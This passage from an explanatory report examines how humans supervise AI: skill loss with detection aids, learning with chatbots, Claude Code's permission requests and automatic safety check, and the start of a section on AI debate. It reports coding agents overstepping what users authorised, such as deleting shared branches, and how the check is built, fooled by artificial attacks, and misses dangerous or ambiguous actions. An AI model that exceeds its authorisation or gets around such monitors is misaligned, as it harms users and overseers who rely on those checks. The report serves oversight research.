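Even if the American gain and the Polish loss were both real, a hospital using the aid could still find adenomas in more patients overall. Suppose the aid works during 95% of colonoscopies and raises the detection rate by 4 percentage points, while the rate falls by 6 points in the other 5%. The hospital would then find adenomas in about 3.5 more patients per hundred than it did before adopting the aid. Only the patients examined while the aid was down would be worse off.

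### Why an organisation might let skill fall

Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of this trade-off, in which staff and an automated checker look for the same kind of error. The checker is unavailable 20% of the time, usually for several periods in a row. Skill fades by 15% each period unless the organisation pays for practice or training. Managers foresee all this and choose the spending that minimises the combined cost of maintaining skill and of missed errors. The organisation bears the full cost of those errors.

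The model treats a person's skill and a checker's output as evidence that adds up. It uses a standard measure of how well someone distinguishes faulty work from sound work, written *d′*:

*d′*² = 0.25 + human skill + checker's evidence

detection rate = Φ(*d′* − 1.645)

The 0.25 stands for what people can notice without special training. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point, and 1.645 comes from assuming that staff wrongly reject 5% of sound work. When the checker fails, its evidence drops to zero and only the first two terms remain.

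Gan and Gan calculated how much skill the organisation would keep with each of three checkers, after a long period without a failure:

| Checker | Its evidence | Skill kept | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
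| More informative | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the most informative checker, the organisation misses fewer than 1% of errors on an ordinary day, but nearly 80% on the day the checker fails. People without special training would miss 87.4%, so by then the experts are only slightly better.

Managers let this happen because skill adds little while a good checker is working. According to the formula, raising skill from 0.48 to 5.12 would lift detection from about 53% to 87% with the weakest checker running, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% with the strongest, for the same training cost. Skill would still be very useful during a failure, but failures in the model are too rare to justify the expense. Averaged over all periods, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% with the weakest, but during failures it misses 41.3%, against 23.0%.

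The managers are not being careless, given what they have chosen to minimise, but they would choose differently if they had to meet a minimum standard at all times. Requiring the organisation to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails would cost nothing extra with the two weaker checkers, because their users already keep enough skill. With the strongest, it would add about 15% to total costs. An organisation that bears only part of the harm has less reason to maintain skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm would detect 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% if it bore all the harm.

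An organisation can also compensate for a checker's failure by having staff flag more cases. If staff with the strongest checker accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, their detection rate when the checker fails rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. In a colonoscopy, that would mean removing more harmless polyps.

### Retraining arrives late

Retraining staff once the checker fails is not enough, as Gan and Gan show in a separate example. Staff in the example need a skill level of 1 to do the job safely, they lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. Staff who start at exactly 1 therefore fall below the safe level, to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729, before the training helps.

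To stay at 1 or above throughout, they must start with enough to survive three rounds of loss:

1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

On the day of the failure, they therefore need about 37% more skill than the job requires. More generally, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods, the starting level must be the required level divided by *q* to the power *L* − 1. The organisation needs less reserve skill if trainees are already in training, if outside experts can step in, or if working without the checker restores skill. It may need no reserve if it can safely stop work until the checker is running again.

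This example also shows that the recovery in the table is optimistic, because training there takes effect after only one period. Detection with the strongest checker therefore rises from 21.5% to 36.2% after one period and 62.6% after five. With a longer delay, detection would stay near 21.5% for longer.

### How far to trust the model

Gan and Gan chose the rate of skill loss, the cost of training and the frequency of failures for illustration, so none of the figures above are measurements. They prove that, under certain conditions, a better checker leads the organisation to invest less in skill, but how much less depends on the numbers they chose.

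The most important condition is that a better checker makes extra human skill less useful while it is working. This can be false, since some tools make expert interpretation more valuable. The model also assumes that:

- the evidence from people and from the checker is independent, so that they do not share the same blind spots;
- errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working, and nobody times them to coincide with a failure;
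- the organisation knows at once that the checker has failed;
- practice and training can restore the skill.

Some of these assumptions fit colonoscopy poorly. When the aid misses a flat growth, nothing alerts the doctor, who may miss it for the same reason. The Polish study doesn't confirm the model either. In the model, people get worse because they practise less, but the Polish doctors were still doing hundreds of unaided colonoscopies.

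Gan and Gan propose an experiment that could separate these explanations. An organisation would give a checking tool to its teams in random order and test them regularly without it, planting known errors where natural ones are too rare. It would also give extra training to some teams, chosen at random. If skill fell only where practice had fallen, and training prevented the loss, the model would have much better support.

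### Paying people to stay alert

Overseers may also keep their skill but stop using it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary produced with the help of generative AI, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. They find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, because reviewers must put effort into checking work that is almost always correct. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

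For example, suppose a manager cannot see how carefully an employee reviews each case, and pays a bonus whenever the case turns out well. Careful review takes effort that the employee values at £1. If the AI is wrong in one case in ten, careful review raises the chance of a bonus by ten percentage points, so a £10 bonus makes it worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in one case in a thousand, the bonus has to be £1,000. The manager would pay it almost every time, because nearly every case turns out well whether or not anyone checks it.

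According to Wharton, a company facing these costs may rationally delay adopting a better system, choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. The problem is less severe when an AI system's weaknesses are predictable, because people can concentrate on the cases where it is likely to fail. Doctors may be able to do this with detection aids. In the study of 17,604 colonoscopies, AI raised detection of ordinary adenomas but not of sessile serrated lesions, a different type of growth that can also become cancer. A doctor who knew this could look especially carefully for sessile serrated lesions.

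The incentive argument fits the speed of the Polish decline better than fading skill does, since attention can slip within weeks. But it is a theory about pay, and nobody measured the Polish doctors' effort or changed how they were rewarded. Planted errors could also help here, because an employer who knows where the errors are can reward people for finding them, rather than for good results that the AI would usually have produced anyway. Employers can plant errors fairly easily in recorded videos or written work, but not during a live colonoscopy.

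## Students and new programmers: forming skill with AI help

The Polish endoscopists had learned to find growths decades before they got an AI aid, but someone who learns a trade with AI help from the start may never acquire the skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who use agents for unfamiliar tasks may never develop the basic skills they need to step in when the agent fails. Theirs is a position paper based on other people's research, but several randomised experiments test the idea more directly. In these experiments, some people learn with an AI assistant and others learn without one, and then everyone takes a test unaided.

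### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code). Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as running a timer while it waits for data. Shen did the work during a fellowship at Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and sells AI coding tools.

The 52 participants wrote Python at least once a week, had tried AI coding assistants and had never used the Trio library. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior in its summary of the study, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

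Each participant had up to 35 minutes to write two short pieces of code, one that ran a timer alongside other functions and one that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The assistant could see their code and would write a complete, correct answer on request. Everyone could search the web, and the researchers told them all to work as fast as possible.

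Participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered finding bugs, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts, skills that Shen and Tamkin chose because people need them to check AI-written code. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points (Shen and Tamkin report 17%) that is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was widest on the debugging questions.

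The assistant did not save a significant amount of time either. People who had it took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for those who didn't. Everyone with the assistant finished, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they had to fix their own errors. They made a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors concerned Trio itself. For example, Python gives a warning when a program sets up an operation but never waits for it, and a programmer has to understand how Trio works to fix that. Someone whose assistant writes correct code the first time doesn't learn this and gets less practice in the debugging that a reviewer needs.

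### Ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how people had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
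| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more able or more curious, and Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison does not show cause and effect. The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the people who had no assistant, so using AI thoughtfully seems to have preserved learning. Only the two people in the last row did clearly better than the group without AI.

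People who kept asking the assistant to check and repair their code scored lowest. They were careful about errors but relied on the assistant to find them. Typing out the code did not help much by itself, since people who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as people who pasted it.

Some participants spent up to 11 minutes in total composing their questions, and Shen and Tamkin suggest that this thinking helped them learn. Shen and Tamkin therefore expect people to learn even less with coding agents, which need fewer questions from the user, but their experiment tested only a chat assistant.

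The pilot studies suggest that employers may struggle to get staff to practise without AI. In the first pilot, about 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens.

### A chatbot that gives only hints

Limiting the tool is another way to make people practise, and it depends less on their restraint. In autumn 2023, Bastani and colleagues tested such a limit on GPT-4 with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024).

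In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised problems on it and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had an ordinary chatbot that would give answers. The last had a chatbot instructed to ask students for their work so far, offer hints and never reveal the full solution.

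*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the results in detail. Each chatbot group's score below is the books-only group's average plus the chatbot's estimated effect, adjusted for students' previous grades.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 64.5% | 31.7% |

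Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the books-only group in practice but 17% worse on the exam. Students with the hint-giving chatbot did far better than the books-only group in practice and about the same on the exam. Restricting the chatbot to hints therefore protected students' skill but did not add to it, despite the large gain in practice.

The two chatbots also differed in accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving hints. The hint-giving chatbot's instructions included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so it rarely misled students. When the researchers repeatedly asked the ordinary chatbot for the answers, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors could have caused some of the harm.

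Bastani and colleagues looked for signs of this and concluded that copying was the main cause. When the ordinary chatbot tended to reason wrongly about a practice problem, students did worse on that problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. If they had absorbed the faulty reasoning, they should have done worse on both.

The students also supervised the chatbot poorly. Its calculation errors lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although the students knew arithmetic well and should have caught the calculation errors more easily. This suggests that they copied answers without following the working. Students with the ordinary chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving chatbot wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. The airline pilots who overrated their manual flying made a similar mistake.

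A more accurate model would not obviously help students learn if they copy its answers. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools the results of many studies, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on learning. Both models are now old, and the comparison cannot show how a model that almost never makes mistakes in school mathematics would affect learning.

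### Experiments that found no harm

AI help can improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

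The same survey reports a study by Fan and colleagues, in which 117 participants wrote better essays with ChatGPT but showed no detectable difference in what they learned. It also covers trials with 1,222 participants in total, who did better while they had AI and worse afterwards. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

*GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in four high-school classes that replaced ordinary English homework with structured GPT-4 sessions. Students who used GPT-4 learned no less than their classmates, and one group learned significantly more.

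In several of these studies, learners who asked for explanations or hints tended to learn more, but the learners usually chose what to ask for. The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence on this point because the researchers randomly chose which classes could get answers.

Claims of large benefits need as much scrutiny as claims of harm. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that Springer Nature retracted a widely cited analysis of 51 studies nearly a year after publishing it, because of concerns about its reliability.

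### Making people think first

Withholding the answer suits a classroom, but people at work usually need the answer. A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision and makes the person think the problem through. Doctors already use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on members of the public. The 199 people in their analysis looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system made suggestions, with errors planted so that it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

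In one forcing design, people made their own choice before they saw the suggestion and could then revise it. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, one of them with a confidence figure when the system was unsure. Some participants also answered questions with no AI at all. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace:

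| Design | Correct on all questions | Correct where the AI was wrong | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Without AI, people answered almost half of the questions in the middle column correctly. With the ordinary designs they got 8% right, so most of the failure came from not using an ability they had. The forcing designs reversed less than half of that drop in accuracy, and none of the three was significantly better than the others. They also didn't improve accuracy over all questions, perhaps because people rejected some good advice too.

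People low in need for cognition, meaning they enjoy mental effort less, gained least. When the AI was wrong, 2% of people high in this trait got both the ingredient and the substitute right with the ordinary designs, compared with 11% with the forcing designs. For people low in it, the figures were 3% and 6%, a difference that chance could explain. Both groups got much better at picking the ingredient, the easier part of the task.

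Users rated the forcing designs as more complex. On average, they also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, though not significantly so. But people who trusted or liked their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses a design by user satisfaction may therefore choose one that makes errors harder to catch. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that excessive interruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

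Buçinca and colleagues measured decisions over about 15 minutes and did not test whether people kept or gained any skill. Making people decide before they see the AI's answer might preserve skill, since they do the task themselves every time. But it would lose much of the time AI saves.

### Training people to find errors

Training people to resist automation bias has a poor record. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that experts are prone to it too and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it. The review predates chatbots and agents, so it doesn't show whether newer kinds of training help people who use them. Buçinca and colleagues describe similar findings from medical diagnosis, where interventions at the moment of decision have improved doctors' accuracy more than education about common errors of judgement.

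Practice at a specific task is more promising. Gan and Gan cite evidence from medical education that simulation with deliberate practice taught particular skills better than traditional clinical training. This fits Shen and Tamkin's debugging results, in which people who had met and fixed more errors were better at finding them. An employer could also use planted errors for training, by showing staff afterwards which ones they missed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching overseers to recognise their own fatigue and rotating them before their attention fails, but the paper does not test these proposals.

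### Months and years later

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the programming task, in an experiment that took about an hour. The Turkish students took each exam in the same session as their practice, and Contractor and Reyes followed up after only a week. These tests came too soon to show whether a programmer who learns little about a library on the first day would catch up within a month, or would keep asking the assistant and never learn it.

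Records of how people practise outside experiments cover longer periods, but establishing causes from them is hard. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a difference in practice style between cohorts of learners that was consistent with AI use. Its tests ruled out some other explanations but did not establish that AI was the cause.

Quizzes and mathematics exams also measure supervision only indirectly. Gan and Gan point out that Shen and Tamkin's experiment is evidence about how people form a skill, not an estimate of how well they would do a particular checking job in the long run. To estimate that, researchers would have to give people real AI output months or years after training and count the errors they caught. New recruits would be the natural group to follow, if companies are still hiring them.

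## Coding agents: asking a person to approve each action

Unlike the chatbot in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, which gave programmers code to run themselves, a coding agent runs its own code. When a user asks it to fix a bug, it reads the project's files, edits some of them and runs a series of commands. A wrong command can delete data or publish something confidential. As a safeguard, Anthropic had its coding agent, Claude Code, ask the user before it acted, which made the user a human in the loop. In August 2026, after testing how well people did this job, Anthropic began to replace most of the requests with an automatic check.

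### What the user sees

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code could originally read and search files freely, but it paused and showed the user the proposed action before running a command or changing a file. The user could allow the action, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about actions of that kind.

It is often hard to tell from a command's wording whether it is safe. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) points out that the same action can be acceptable or forbidden depending on what the user has authorised. In one example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user said "cancel my job",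 and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. In both cases, the agent was trying to do what the user wanted. To catch the error, the user had to work out what the command would affect and compare that with the original request, perhaps after doing the same for many other commands that day.

### Approving more, interrupting more

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because attentive users would approve just as many if 97% of the commands were harmless and useful. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task. So people are willing to refuse the agent when they can read what it proposes and have an opinion about it. But many of those refusals presumably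 concern taste or direction, so they show that people read plans, not that they find dangers in them.

Many users had already turned off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had given standing permission for some commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. In those sessions, an automatic check adds review where no person was reviewing actions.

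People also supervise differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data that Anthropic released in February 2026. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

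However, interruptions are weak evidence of good supervision. Users said they made 32% of them to supply missing technical context or a correction, but another 17% came because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. People who keep using the agent for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start, and nobody counted the errors that either group missed.

In the same data, the very longest stretches that Claude Code worked without a person stepping in grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. Among customers who build agents on Anthropic's models, people had some oversight of 87% of the agents' actions in simple tasks but 67% in complex ones.

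### One dangerous command for each tester

For its August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing harmful ran, even if the tester approved the command. Anthropic also tested its automatic check, called auto mode, on the same commands.

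The check is a separate language model that evaluates potentially harmful actions before they run. It receives the user's requests and the proposed action but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence the decision. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

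The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 commands that the check missed. Stopping every command that either the check or a person rejected would have raised the total caught from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The other 110 would have passed both.

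The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had done as well on these as they did overall. Those commands may therefore have been harder for people to recognise too, whereas Gan and Gan's model assumes that people and checkers do not share blind spots.

The figure of 943 assumes that the person and the check can each block a command. If the user could instead overrule the check, and judged the commands it blocked no better than the testers did, the user would let 800 of the 937 through. A warning would probably make people more careful, but the study did not test this. The effect of a warning matters in practice because the agent sometimes asks the user to approve what the check has blocked.

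The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. The decline could also partly reflect that testers who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests, and Anthropic does not report whether it randomised when each tester saw the dangerous command.

Fatigue explains little of the overall failure. Even near the start, the testers blocked only 17% of dangerous commands. If they had kept up that rate throughout, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143.

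### How far the result carries over to real work

Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product and published the result in the announcement of its new default setting. It also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, since it reports that at business customers that adopted auto mode, users complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). This doesn't make the count of blocked commands wrong, but an outside group has more reason to look for conditions where the check does badly.

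The testers had little to lose, whereas a developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the request and knows better what the command would destroy. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Ordinary users could therefore catch more or less than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match the check.

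A check could also score well by blocking nearly everything, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused in this study. In an earlier test, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, which suggests that it was not blocking indiscriminately. False alarms matter for safety as well as convenience, because users who tire of wrong refusals may switch a check off or give the agent broader permissions, as *Same Operation, Different Permission* warns.

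The same earlier test also covered dangerous actions. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%, so this result is consistent with the 11% missed in the later study. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Only the user knows what they agreed to, which is a good reason to keep asking them about some actions. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people working on their own projects do catch some overreach. Anthropic wrote at the time that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the check was arguably a step backwards.

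Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, some with manual approval and some with auto mode. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged all of them for review. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant something the user could easily undo in their own workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was lower with auto mode at every level of severity.

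Unlike the tester study, this comparison involves real projects, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic had told them that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. If they took that advice, the manual sessions would have included more work on live databases, and so more opportunities for serious harm, however well people reviewed it. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. Anthropic reports no comparison between the model's grades and human grades.

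### Outside assessments

The least favourable test came from outside the company. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of the check in April, using tasks that stated the user's aim clearly but deliberately left unclear how far the agent was allowed to go in pursuing it. The system missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because it did not submit every action to the check. Of the actions it did submit, the check missed 70% of the unacceptable ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

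Ji and colleagues say their result differs from Anthropic's because they tested a different kind of work, and they do not consider the two contradictory. Anthropic's testers and the later check faced commands that were clearly dangerous. Together, the studies suggest that an automatic check does well on obvious dangers and much worse when the right decision depends on what the user meant. Ji and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, so nobody knows whether users would have done better. They might have, since the ambiguity was about their own intentions.

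Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with artificial attacks in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% over all the attacks, including a set that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic. Apollo was working with the company, so the test was only partly independent. It does show that a company can correct a weakness in an automatic check for every user at once, which is much faster than retraining the users.

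The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that the check works better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He prefers limits that don't depend on human or machine judgement. In March 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that he trusted an isolated environment with fixed limits on files and network connections far more than a check based on a language model. Anthropic agrees that isolation is safe, but finds it laborious, because someone has to configure every new capability and many tasks need network access.

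Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans in August. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, with exceptions that include a configuration for health data. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A study in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands casts some doubt on that advice. However, the study tested only routine approvals, and reviewing a few important actions may well be a different task from approving hundreds of routine ones.

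### Whether better-designed work would help

Mitchell and colleagues argue that approval fails because companies have designed the overseer's job badly. The user has to pursue their own goal while judging the safety of every step from long technical output. Developers build the display around what the agent produces, when they should start from what a person needs to judge it. If they are right, the 13.6% figure measures how people perform in a badly designed job, and a better design might improve their performance a lot.

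Mitchell and colleagues first suggest adding deliberate friction. Users could record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question at a risky moment, such as what they are assuming when they approve. Agents could also ask less often, finishing a unit of work and then showing all the changes together. Organisations could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and protect time for people to practise the underlying work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues would also separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work goes through. That would be a large change for coding agents, because the person who approves the command usually also wants the task finished.

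Researchers have tested little of this on agents. Mitchell and colleagues take most of the remedies from other fields and call for studies to evaluate them. They report no trial of friction, rotation or protected practice with people who approve an agent's actions. Deliberate friction has experimental support, but Buçinca and colleagues tested it on people choosing food ingredients. The case for rotation draws on work such as a 1996 study of people monitoring automated systems, and the case for protected practice draws on what happens to experts who stop doing a task.

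Two other proposals from Mitchell and colleagues have come closer to being tested. The first is to plant known errors to see whether overseers still catch them, which Anthropic's study did with 1,053 people. The study showed that an employer could measure approval this way, but not whether people improve once they learn what they missed. The second is to use automatic checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval, so that people decide only what requires judgement. Auto mode does some of this, but Anthropic tested it as a replacement for the human reviewer, not as a way to give that reviewer fewer and better questions.

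Breaks and rotation reduce fatigue, so at best they might have kept the testers catching 17% of the dangerous commands, as they did early on. Any large improvement would have to come from changing what people see and how often the agent asks them. An experiment could test this by giving randomly chosen testers far fewer requests, each stating plainly what the action would affect, and planting the same dangerous commands. If those testers caught most of the commands, Mitchell and colleagues would have a strong case, but if the testers still caught only one in six, there would be little reason to keep asking people for approval.

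Users seem to want fewer approval requests. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The respondents' most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

Some of the remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how long people spend on each approval, or how often they disagree with the agent, is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge performance. Doing nothing may make the problem worse over time, because AI companies often train their systems on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour agents that write smooth, confident summaries, which make careful review less likely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest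 this as a possible feedback loop but have not measured it.

### How developers oversee agents in practice

Interviews with experienced users show that approving single actions is a small part of how they oversee coding agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Nearly all of them used agents several times a week. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits and standing instructions before the agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work, and reviewed the result.

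Most of the developers never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did usually skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because developers had split the work into small pieces that the agent finished quickly. Correcting an agent halfway through was also unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers put much more of their effort into planning. They agreed on the design with the agent before it wrote any code, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves to show what they wanted. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found that developers worked on the plan so that they would have less to supervise later. This may help explain why Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Changing the result is easier at the planning stage, when there is nothing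 to undo.

Developers discussed reviewing the finished work more than any other form of oversight, and they found it hard. The agent produced a lot of code, which they understood less well than code they had written themselves, and after each correction they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. A few still read every line, particularly when the code was part of a larger system. One developer was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

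Most developers relied on shortcuts, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four. Developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas, they trusted the agent because they could not check its work. One had released a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing the code line by line and finding that it "looked legit".

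Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can inspect everything an agent does. Each still fails in a predictable way. Tests catch only what someone thought to test for, and a plan helps only if the agent keeps to it. Anthropic's incident log consists largely of cases in which the agent did something its user never asked for, and reading the plan would not have revealed an action that was not in it. Reviewing plans and checking actions therefore catch different errors. An organisation could mostly automate the checking of actions and still need people to review plans.

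The interviews cannot show how well any of this works, because the researchers asked developers what they did but did not count the errors the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 were experienced, heavy users of agents. They were supervising mid-2025 agents on tasks small enough to review in one sitting. Skipping live monitoring is reasonable when an agent finishes in a few minutes and the developer can read the result, but it becomes riskier as agents work for hours at a time.

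## Debate between AI systems: helping a person judge what they cannot check

The developer who released a feature in Go barely knew the language, so he might not have recognised a mistake even with fewer approval requests. Research on scalable oversight is meant to help people in his position, and its leading method is debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a person who knows less than either of them decides which is right. The developer might have been able to follow an argument about one line of the program, even though he could not judge the whole of it.

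### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Two systems see a question, and each states its answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a training method. A developer would reward the winners of many debates, usually between a system and a copy of itself, and could then use the trained system without holding a debate over every answer.

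A long sum shows why this might help a weak judge. Suppose an AI system, the claimant, says that 1,024 numbers add up to 52,000, when the true total is 51,900. The judge can add two numbers and look up any entry in the list, but has no time to add up the whole list. A second system, the challenger, disputes the total. The claimant must then give a sum for each half of the list, and the two sums must add up to 52,000. At least one must be wrong, because the correct sums add up to 51,900. The challenger names a wrong half, the claimant splits that half in two, and the two systems repeat this until one number is left.

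| Round | Entries in dispute | Claimant's sums for the two halves | True sums | Challenger names |
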